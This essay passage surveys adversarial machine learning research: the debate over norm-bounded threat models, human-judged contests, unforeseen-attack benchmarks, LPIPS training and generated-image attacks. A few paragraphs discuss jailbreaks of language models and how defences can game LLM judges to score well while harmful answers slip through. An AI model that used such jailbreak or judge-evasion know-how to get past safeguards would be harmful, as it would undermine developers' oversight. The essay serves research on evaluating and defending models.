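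Nicholas Carlini, who helped make norm-bounded attacks standard, has described how such work could crowd out other topics. In 2017 Carlini and his doctoral adviser published an attack that worked with all the common norms. *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* (Carlini, 2022) reports that the 2017 paper had become the sixth most cited ever published at a computer security conference. It had more citations than the papers that introduced some of the main techniques for breaking ciphers, though Carlini considers that work about a hundred times more important. The 2017 paper mentioned only norm-bounded attacks and left out the earlier security literature, which Carlini hadn't read. Newcomers now sometimes use it as their introduction to the field, so they may learn about norm balls before spam or malware.

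The charge that norm-based research displaced better security work is plausible but unproven, because nobody has measured what the researchers would otherwise have done. Many came from machine learning and might have chosen another machine-learning problem. Some also did the applied work that critics wanted, such as Florian Tramèr, who studied both networks trained on several norms and attacks against real ad-blockers. Defenders can argue either that norm-based research is worth doing whatever its effect on security, or that it does make systems more secure.

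### Progress that anyone can check

Automatic labels let researchers make claims that others can test. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a stated threat model, the claim that a defence works is often either impossible or trivial to refute. A claim of 70% accuracy under every L∞ change of up to 8/255 can be refuted, but not trivially. On this view, the refuted defences are a sign that the field was working as a science should.

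A well-known example is defensive distillation, which trains one network on another's output probabilities. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) recounts that early tests suggested it cut the success rate of attacks to 0.5%, but that a better attack then succeeded every time. The refutation was this clear only because everyone agreed on what counted as a successful attack.

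Refutation takes skill, however, and a flawed test can mislead people until someone repeats it properly. Gilmer and colleagues found papers in which a defence did better against an attacker who could see inside the model than against one who couldn't. This makes no sense, because the first attacker can always copy the second. They call this hardness inversion, and it usually means the stronger attack got stuck. Mangal and colleagues stress that certification avoids this problem inside the ball, because no later attack can overturn a valid proof.

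Results since 2018 support this defence. At the usual L∞ budget on CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy rose from 45.8% in 2017 to 75.28%, even though the standard attack became stronger.

The usual robustness score leaves out much of what attackers do. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, notes that it assumes the worst change to each image but averages over randomly chosen images. A real attacker who finds one image that works can submit it again and again. Suppose that a network misclassifies 2% of ordinary images and an attacker may submit 10,000. The attacker finds an error after about 50 tries and repeats it 9,950 times, for an error rate of about 99.5%. Adversarial training doesn't help, because the network gives the same wrong answer each time. Goodfellow suggests studying models that keep changing after their release, but researchers who aim to improve the usual score have no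 reason to do so.

How much this gap matters depends on the attacker's situation. Goodfellow considers an intruder who wears patterned glasses to try to get through a guarded entrance. If the intruder can't practise and risks arrest after a failed attempt, the average is informative because it gives the share of people who could get in with the right glasses. If a group owns a copy of the system, it can test all its members in private and send whoever the glasses work for. The average then shows only how hard it is to find such a person.

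The average is least useful for a detector of faked political images. A propagandist can upload many fakes from anonymous accounts and needs only one to get past the detector. People may then find that image more believable than if there had been no detector.

### Starting with the simple case

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a field that can't solve its simplest problem seems unlikely to solve harder ones. Their paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, was retitled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* for publication in 2026. Resisting small perturbations is about as simple as a security problem in machine learning can be, because the attacker's budget is a single number, success means a wrong label, and gradients help researchers find strong attacks. The problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

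This argument is strong where a real attacker can also make the small changes that the norm allows. Elsewhere, defending against realistic attacks can be easier than defending against every change within the norm ball, as it was for the malware detectors that learned to resist MalGuise but not PGD. The spam researchers also made progress without solving any version of the norm problem, because their filter only had to stop a common trick rather than every possible email.

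Solving the simple case may also fail to help with the harder ones. Carlini explains that researchers studied constrained attacks because they are harder to carry out, so an attacker who succeeds with a tiny change should also succeed with a large one. The difficulty is reversed for a defender, because tiny changes are easier to stop than large ones.

Rando and colleagues add a comparison with large language models. Much of the field now studies jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. In image research the right answer depends on the input, so researchers confine the attacker to an Lp ball to keep the cat from being turned into a dog. A jailbroken model's answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so researchers let the attacker write anything, which is the kind of realism the critics had asked for in 2018.

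The shift to language models has made results much harder to measure. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even a useless one. If a defence filters answers in much the same way as the judge, it can get an almost perfect score and still let through harmful answers that the judge misses. Gradients are less helpful with text, because a program can't change a word by a tiny amount. Automated searches tend to produce gibberish, and people still find the most damaging prompts. Companies also update their models without notice, so researchers can't be sure of repeating an earlier test.

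Rando and colleagues conclude that another decade of work may bring little progress. They offer case studies but no experiment, and many of the difficulties come from language models themselves and would exist even if every researcher had ignored norm balls from the start. The comparison still shows that realistic threat models have drawbacks, which Gilmer and colleagues only partly foresaw when they called for better ways to measure security.

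Rando and colleagues also give the opposing view, that problems look harder because the field has finally turned to real threats. Researchers could have studied bounded problems in text, such as jailbreaks that add only a fixed-length prefix, but they have mostly chosen not to. Rando and colleagues would like more such well-defined problems for scientific work, though they don't argue that solving one would make a chatbot secure.

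### What carries over from the norm ball

Mangal and colleagues call norm robustness the bedrock of other kinds of robustness. This could mean that the methods carry over to other kinds of input changes, or that the robustness itself does.

Methods from norm-based research are also useful outside it. Attacks, training and proofs work in much the same way when a researcher limits the angle of a rotation instead of the change to each pixel, and occlusion training used PGD to fill in its rectangles. This is a good reply to the claim that the research produced nothing of practical use, although people who started from realistic attacks might have developed similar tools.

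The evidence that norm robustness carries over to other kinds of change is weaker. Mangal and colleagues cite two studies in which better norm robustness came with better resistance to other changes, but the tests on rotations, glasses and Windows malware often found little or no benefit. Robustness drops even when only the norm changes. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports tests of ten networks from the RobustBench leaderboard under several norms. Their average robustness across the norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than their L∞ robustness, and their robustness in the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. The networks trained on L∞ changes were consistently weakest against L1 attacks. The critics' complaint that solutions don't generalise is therefore still reasonable, though a loss of 23.5 points is far from a complete failure.

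### Guarantees need a precise set of inputs

Mangal and colleagues also defend the norm ball as a basis for proofs. A proof of robustness has to state exactly which inputs it covers. An Lp ball may be crude, but it is precise enough to reason about mathematically, and nobody has a formula for "every picture that still shows this cat". One could train a second network to judge whether two pictures show the same thing, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, and any guarantee that relied on the second network would then be worthless.

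This is a sound argument for defining the covered inputs precisely, but it doesn't favour Lp norms over other precise definitions. A limit on the angle of rotation is just as exact. A rule that malware authors may only add features to a program is too, and it already supports a proof that doesn't use a norm. For text and other sequences, Cullen and colleagues point to certificates based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another.

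The choice among such sets of changes should depend on what attackers can do. If no exact set describes that well, a company may have to choose between a proof about a poorly matched set and a less certain test of the changes attackers could make. A proof about small changes can still be useful if attackers could make them, but the company needs to know how much the proof covers. Cullen and colleagues note that a certified radius of 2 means little by itself, because every other genuine input might lie within that distance in one dataset and none might in another.

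### Benefits outside security

Norm-bounded training can be worthwhile even without an attacker. Mangal and colleagues cite studies that link it to better transfer learning, in which a network trained for one task serves as the starting point for another. They also cite work on recognising unfamiliar inputs and on making a network's answers easier to interpret. Goodfellow's lecture gives an example from semi-supervised learning, where only some training examples have labels. Virtual adversarial training had performed best in a thorough comparison of semi-supervised techniques.

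Some of these benefits came as a surprise. Style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the manner of a given painting, works with some older networks but fails with ordinary ResNets, a newer design. Reiichiro Nakano found that it works with a ResNet trained to be norm robust, although nobody had trained the network for that purpose. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, followed up by measuring how much each network's early layers react to small changes. They found that the older networks that suit style transfer have unusually stable early layers.

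Norm-bounded attacks can also help engineers find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas an attack program can search for it deliberately. If a determined attacker can't make the system fail, it is unlikely to fail by chance. But this applies only to the kinds of change the attacker tried, so searching for pixel noise that makes a self-driving car fail doesn't replace testing the car in fog.

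These are reasons to do the research, and the critics accepted such reasons from the start. Gilmer and colleagues suggested presenting defences against small perturbations as contributions to machine learning, because errors that an attack program finds are still errors and worth removing. Norm-robust training then has to be compared with other ways of getting each claimed benefit. A company that wants better transfer learning, for example, should compare a norm-robust network with the best ordinary one.

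### Small changes as basic science

The most interesting scientific result came from Engstrom, Ilyas, Mądry and their co-authors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Many researchers had assumed that a network fails on small changes because of some flaw in its training, which a better network wouldn't have. The experiment tested whether the changes contain useful information:

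1. Take a picture of a dog and use PGD to alter it slightly until a network calls it a cat.
2. Label the altered picture "cat", although to a person it still shows a dog.
3. Do the same for the whole training set, always moving each category to the same wrong one.
4. Train a new network on these pictures and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

The new network learned to classify the ordinary pictures. It must have learned from the faint patterns that PGD had added, because ears and tails went with the wrong labels in its training data. Those patterns therefore help to predict what a picture shows, which is why networks use them even though people can't see them.

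Justin Gilmer, the lead author of the 2018 critique, and Dan Hendrycks replied in the online journal *Distill*. They saw the result as one case of the familiar problem that networks rely on superficial patterns and fail when those patterns change. Adversarial training can shift a network's reliance from some patterns to others, which can make it worse at handling ordinary disturbances such as fog. They urged researchers to study a much wider range of changes, and considered Lp robustness mostly detached from security.

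Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues largely agreed. They wrote that norm-bounded changes are a very small subset of the changes a network should withstand, but that their subject was whether networks and people rely on the same features. They argued that if networks also used other strange patterns that people can't interpret, this would only strengthen their case. They conceded to another commenter that some adversarial examples come from flaws in training. The exchange did not undermine their scientific result, which makes no claim about real attackers.

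The norm ball suits this kind of work because it keeps the changes small. If the altered dog had looked like a cat, the experiment would have shown nothing new. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another explanation in its title. Superposition is the idea that a network stores more features than it has units by letting them overlap.

### Defending the security claim

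Defenders of norm-based research say much less about security itself. Their main argument about security is that an attacker with more freedom can usually make small changes too, which is true of some systems but not others. A more modest argument is that any improvement helps, even if it stops only some attacks.

Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate can bring a real improvement, but fear that talk of a "guarantee" will more often produce "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them much. They also reject the defence that current methods are meant only for experts, because experts have to explain the methods' limits to managers and customers who may not understand them.

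The concern that certificates will mislead companies is a prediction about how people will behave, and Cullen and colleagues give no example of this happening. Few organisations use certified defences, so there has been little opportunity for it. But the danger comes from how people describe the research, which authors can easily correct. The claim that a network resists L∞ changes of up to 8/255 is much weaker than the claim that it is secure.

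In November 2026, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* still presented imperceptible changes as evidence of both a security flaw and a failure of interpretability. The security claim depends on where the network is used and who would want to fool it. The interpretability claim doesn't, because a network that reacts to invisible noise plainly doesn't process images the way people do.

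Some of the people who built the field now make much the same argument as its critics. Carlini wrote in 2022 that attackers are free to make very large changes or invent an entirely new input. In 2026, Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, named two valid reasons for research on attacks against machine learning: to study real vulnerabilities and to advance scientific understanding. They want each paper to state its reason and readers to judge it on that basis. By that standard, a paper on norm balls can succeed as science without protecting anyone, and a paper on a real system can be valuable even if its measurements are rough.

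## Evaluations proposed in place of the norm ball

Making a real system safer requires a way to measure success outside the norm ball, and the main obstacle is labelling. An altered picture inside a small ball keeps the original's label, but one outside it has to be labelled again according to what it shows. Since 2018 researchers have got these labels from human judges, from the people who design the alterations, or from a second neural network.

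### A contest with human judges

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) appeared in September 2018, two months after Gilmer and colleagues released their critique, and proposed a contest with no limit on the size of a change. Goodfellow was one of the organisers. Defenders would submit a classifier that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers would receive its code and weights and could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, and a single confident wrong answer would break the defence. The public announcement, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018), suggested taking new photographs, rendering 3D models, editing images or using a generative model.

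The organisers chose birds and bicycles because people can reliably tell them apart and ordinary networks can classify unaltered pictures perfectly, but they thought the task was too hard for a program that doesn't use machine learning.

At least three people would judge each submission, and all had to be certain that it showed one object and not the other. The object had to fill at least half of the picture, with no part cut off and nothing in front of it. It couldn't be a toy or a painting, although a photorealistic rendering was acceptable. These rules make the labels hard to dispute, but they exclude some attacks that people use. The judges would have to reject a picture of a bicycle with a patch pasted over it, or one cropped as heavily as a pirated boxing match. The contest was more restricted than its name suggests, though attackers could still change the background, lighting or viewpoint.

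A defence could abstain on every picture an attacker sent and still win. To rule out classifiers that always abstain, the organisers required correct answers on 80% of a private set of clean pictures. Whether a classifier that meets this requirement is useful depends on what happens when it abstains. Brown and colleagues give the example of a home assistant that can ask its owner when it isn't sure who should receive a message. A site with a million uploads a day would need people to check 200,000 pictures daily if its classifier abstained on a fifth of them.

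Half of the prize money would go to the first defence that stayed unbroken for 90 days after the organisers put a prize on it, and the other half would go to attackers. Each week the organisers would publish the new attack pictures, and any later defence had to withstand all of them before it could enter. Each team could send only ten submissions a day because people had to look at every one. Even so, a team that used its full allowance for 90 days would generate at least 2,700 human judgements.

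A winning defence would have survived people who could study it and change their approach, which is better evidence than surviving a fixed attack program, but still not proof. Ninety days without a successful attack might mean that the classifier was very good or that few skilled people had tried to break it, and the organisers had not yet decided how large the prize would be.

### What became of the contest

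The organisers first ran a warm-up with fixed attacks to check that the task was solvable. The contest's GitHub page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists 1,000 pictures altered within an L∞ ball, 100 altered within an L2 ball, and 1,000 rotated or shifted. The table gives the percentage that each classifier got right when it could abstain on a fifth of the pictures.

| Entry | Date | Rotated or shifted | L∞ attack | L2 attack |
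|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Zhang and Li | January 2019 | 99.5 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Qin and Uesato | December 2019 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

After the December 2019 entry, the organisers wrote that they were verifying it and preparing to launch the full contest. The page still carried that notice in November 2025, so the two-sided contest apparently never opened.

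The perfect warm-up score is weak evidence of security, as Brown and colleagues had warned. They wrote a defence a few lines long that completely stopped both norm-ball attacks. It added random noise to each picture and rounded the classifier's probabilities to 0 or 1. The L2 attack follows the border between two answers, and the noise kept moving that border. The L∞ attack estimates a gradient from small differences in the probabilities, and the rounding erased them. The defence did nothing against rotations and shifts, because the attack program tried them all. Qin and Uesato's entry used adversarial training and was probably a real improvement, but only the contest, which never opened, could have tested it against people trying to break it.

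### Testing on changes the model has not seen

Gilmer and colleagues had recommended an evaluation that is easier to run, in which researchers collect families of transformations that preserve what a picture shows, train a model on some of them, and test it on the others. Testing on different families matters because a network can learn to handle almost any one kind of distortion. Networks trained on CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots, can read them better than people do, but may not be able to read text distorted in a new way.

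They considered a test with random changes, such as fog or lines, more reliable than searching for the worst change in a norm ball, because weak searches had made so many published defences look stronger than they were. They also expected the test to be limited, because random changes fool a network less often than optimised ones. A model that passes might still fail against an attacker who can compute the worst fog or lines.

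Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark that also used unseen changes but optimised each one. Their snow attack, for example, draws snowflakes on a photograph and then uses the network's gradient to adjust their brightness and direction. The optimised flakes were fainter than random ones but did more damage. The other unseen attacks add fog or a wavy texture called Gabor noise, warp the picture as if it were rubber, alter it in the compressed form that JPEG files use, or make an L1 change.

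These attacks differ in strength, so raw accuracies are hard to compare. For each attack A, Kang and colleagues add up a model's accuracy at six sizes of distortion and divide by the best that training on A itself could achieve:

score(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies under A) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on A)

They then average the score over the six unseen attacks. An average of 50 means that a model does roughly half as well as it would if its developers had known the attacks in advance. Testing attacks at several sizes guards against a misleading result. One L2-trained network, for example, seemed to resist small warps well but failed on larger ones.

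| Training, on 100 ImageNet categories | Clean accuracy (%) | Score under L∞ attack | Average score on unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L2, best budget | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ and L2 together | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Norm-based training helped a great deal here, which is evidence that it can improve robustness to unseen attacks. But raising the L∞ budget from 4 to 16 steps improved the L∞ score while lowering the score on unseen attacks. A developer who watched only the L∞ score would have kept raising the budget after robustness to unseen attacks began to fall. Training on both norms took twice as much computing power as training on L2 alone and gained only 0.2 points.

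### The larger benchmark of 2023

In October 2023 Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues published a much larger version under the same title. It has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new, and none is an Lp change to the pixels. The score is now the unweighted average of accuracy over eight of the attacks, on all of ImageNet. One of the eight lays wood-grain rings over the picture, and another scatters coloured polygons on it. Developers may use the other eleven attacks to tune their defences.

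The attacks fit Demetrio and colleagues' general recipe, with δ as the distortion's settings, such as the brightness of each snowflake. An Lp norm still applies, but it limits these settings instead of the pixels, so PGD can search for the worst settings.

The last column of this table is the lowest of the eight accuracies. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Clean | L∞ attack, 4/255 | Average of eight attacks | Worst of the eight |
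|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| ViT-base, L∞-trained | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images, has the highest average without adversarial training. (Elsewhere the paper gives its L∞ accuracy as 27.7%, which may be a copying error.) ConvNeXt-V2-large misclassifies every image under L∞ attack, but its average is higher than that of both adversarially trained ResNets. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that Lp robustness is not necessary for robustness to unforeseen attacks.

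That conclusion holds for the average across attacks, which suits a defender who expects a random mixture of attackers, but not for an attacker who can choose which attack to use. ConvNeXt-V2-large classifies 39% of warped images correctly but none of those altered by the JPEG attack, so anyone able to use the JPEG attack would always succeed. Even DINOv2 can be right on at most 14.2% of images against someone who tries all eight attacks.

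Whoever designs the attacks also decides, in effect, that they don't change a picture's correct label. Kang and colleagues stopped increasing a distortion once its pictures confused people. Kaufmann and colleagues checked with human participants that the medium strength, which they use for the main score, preserves what a picture shows. Checking a kind of distortion this way takes much less work than judging every picture, but it doesn't guarantee that each image keeps its label.

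The benchmark's main weakness is that its attacks are no longer unforeseen once they are published. The rules forbid training on the eight attacks, but they don't stop a developer from trying many designs and keeping the one with the best score. The list also reflects what researchers could optimise with gradients, and it includes no attack that deletes a logo or films a television screen.

### Letting a network measure similarity

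A more ambitious proposal keeps the limit on distance from the original input but replaces the Lp norm with a different measure of distance. Gilmer and colleagues had called for a measure covering changes nobody can see, visible changes, and changes that destroy the content. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, attempted the first part of this range with LPIPS, a learned distance that Glaze later used to limit its alterations.

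To compare two pictures, LPIPS passes each of them through an image network and records how strongly the units in every layer respond. If φ(x) is the scaled list of responses to picture x, the distance is

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖2

This distance is also an L2 norm, but it measures differences in what the network detects. Moving a pen stroke one pixel sideways changes the pixels a lot but may make little difference to a network that responds to strokes.

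Laidlaw and colleagues trained networks on the worst changes within a fixed LPIPS distance, then tested them on five kinds of attack not used in training: L∞, L2, JPEG, spatial warping and recolouring. The table shows percentage accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories. "All five" counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under all five attacks. The last column shows accuracy under a sixth attack, which searches an LPIPS ball directly and uses a separate network, AlexNet, to measure distance.

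| Training | Clean | Average of the five | All five | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 81.7 | 22.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 39.5 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| LPIPS | 72.6 | 46.4 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

Accuracy against an attacker who can pick any of the five attacks was more than twice that of L2 training. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' sizes, which are similar when measured by LPIPS but differ enormously in Lp distance. An Lp ball that held all five would therefore be far too large to train on.

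The approach also compares well with training on several attacks at once. On CIFAR-10, the most robust LPIPS-trained network withstood every one of four attacks on 27.8% of images. A network trained on those four attacks did so on 21.4% and took about four times as long to train. However, it was more accurate on unaltered images (84.0% against 71.6%).

On ImageNet too, LPIPS and L2 training add many ordinary errors. If all errors do equal harm, then by the break-even rule LPIPS training is worthwhile only when at least about a third of all inputs come from attackers who can choose among the five. For L2 training, the share is more than half.

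In the last column of the table, the LPIPS-trained network is right only 2.4% of the time under the LPIPS attack. Part of the reason could be that training measured perceptual distance with the network itself, while the attack measured it with AlexNet. But a network trained with AlexNet as the distance measure did even worse, at 1.6%. Training also used a faster and less thorough version of the attack. The resistance to the other five attacks is real, but it may depend on those attacks being weaker searches of roughly the same set of altered images.

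### Whether the ruler can be fooled

Two years earlier, Gilmer and colleagues had objected that the best available measures of similarity rely on deep networks, which are what the test is supposed to examine. If LPIPS rates two pictures as close when people see different things, the test counts a reasonable answer as an error. If it rates two pictures as far apart when people see no difference, the test leaves out an attack that works. This concern is greatest for the network in the table above, because its training used the network itself to measure similarity. Training with AlexNet as the measure instead lowered accuracy against all five attacks from 32.5% to 25.5%.

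Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether LPIPS distance matches human perception. Participants saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then a second picture, and said whether the two were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers, some of them about pictures from the team's own LPIPS attacks. Across attacks, the average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference, using the best version of LPIPS. L2 distance did worse than even a distance computed with an untrained network.

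This is good evidence against the suspicion that LPIPS attacks only exploit flaws in LPIPS as a measure of visible change, but it isn't conclusive. The correlation compares averages for whole attacks, and an attacker needs only one image for which LPIPS is wrong. The participants also saw only seven kinds of attack, so the study can't show how LPIPS would rate kinds of change that hadn't yet been invented.

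Better perceptual distances fix the mismatch that Sharif and colleagues found between Lp norms and human vision. But even a perfect one would leave the critics' larger complaint unanswered, because it would still apply only to attackers who have to hide the change. Laidlaw and colleagues aim to cover changes that people can't see, and they say that a visible patch falls outside their threat model. The garish border, the scribbled background and the restyled logo fall outside it too.

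### Pictures made from scratch

A generative model can produce a new picture instead of altering an existing one, so testing with one comes closer to modeling attackers who choose their own starting point. For years such attacks were too unreliable to serve as a benchmark. Kang and colleagues left them out in 2019 because one attack worked only on simple kinds of image and another inherited its generator's instability. Kaufmann and colleagues added in 2023 that it is often hard to limit how far a generated picture may stray.

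Image generators have since become good enough for the method to work on ordinary ImageNet categories. Reznik and colleagues showed this in November 2026 with pictures that one norm-robust network classified as a lion and another as a race car. These pictures have no original to supply the label, and the category requested from the generator is a poor substitute because a search that rewards mistakes tends to drift towards pictures that are hard for anyone to name.

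Reznik and colleagues avoided the need for a label by finding pictures on which two networks disagreed and asking people to choose between the networks' answers. But their standard was looser than that of the bird-or-bicycle contest. Individuals matched the majority about 86% of the time, so if every picture were equally clear, three independent judges would all agree on only about 64% of them. Because people had to choose one of the two answers, a picture that showed neither could still produce a majority. This standard is acceptable for measuring how human and machine categories differ, but the organisers of a contest with prize money would probably have to discard a third or more of the pictures.

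### Choosing a test

| Test | Realism | Cost | Repeatability | What a pass would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-judged contest | High, apart from the rules on valid pictures | Prizes and months of judging | Low, since it depends on who enters | Capable people with full access failed for 90 days |
| Unseen transformations | Moderate, since researchers choose the list | Several optimised attacks per picture | High | Good accuracy under those distortions |
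| LPIPS ball | Low wherever attackers can make visible changes | One demanding attack per picture | High, if everyone uses the same ruler | One search found few errors among near-identical pictures |
| Generated pictures | High for attackers who start from scratch | Thousands of generated pictures per error, plus judges | Moderate, since each search finds different pictures | A particular generator and search found few errors |

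Unlike a certificate, these tests do not prove that a classifier is robust, but they cover a much larger set of changes. In all of them, a failure is more informative than a pass, because one clear picture of a bird that a classifier labels a bicycle with high confidence is enough to show that it makes such mistakes.

Cost and repeatability probably explain why the norm ball remains the usual test. A researcher can test a new idea overnight with an automatic benchmark, whereas a contest needs sponsors, judges and opponents who keep taking part. When Scionis and colleagues compared 30 defences in 2026, they expanded the test to four norms but added no other kind of test.

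The trade-off is less severe for inputs other than photographs. In the 2021 phishing contest, a program could check that an edited page still looked exactly the same, and researchers who attacked PDF detectors ran each altered file to check whether it was still malicious. A test can be realistic, easy to run and repeatable when a machine can verify that an attack still works.

Gilmer and colleagues doubted that researchers should start with a general benchmark for attackers who need only a plausible picture, or any picture with the right content. They thought these threats differed too much between applications, and advised researchers to solve specific ones first. A social media site, for example, could collect the borders, crops and scribbles that users have already tried against its upload filter, then train the filter on some kinds and test it on the rest. Its moderators could judge the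 pictures as part of their ordinary work.
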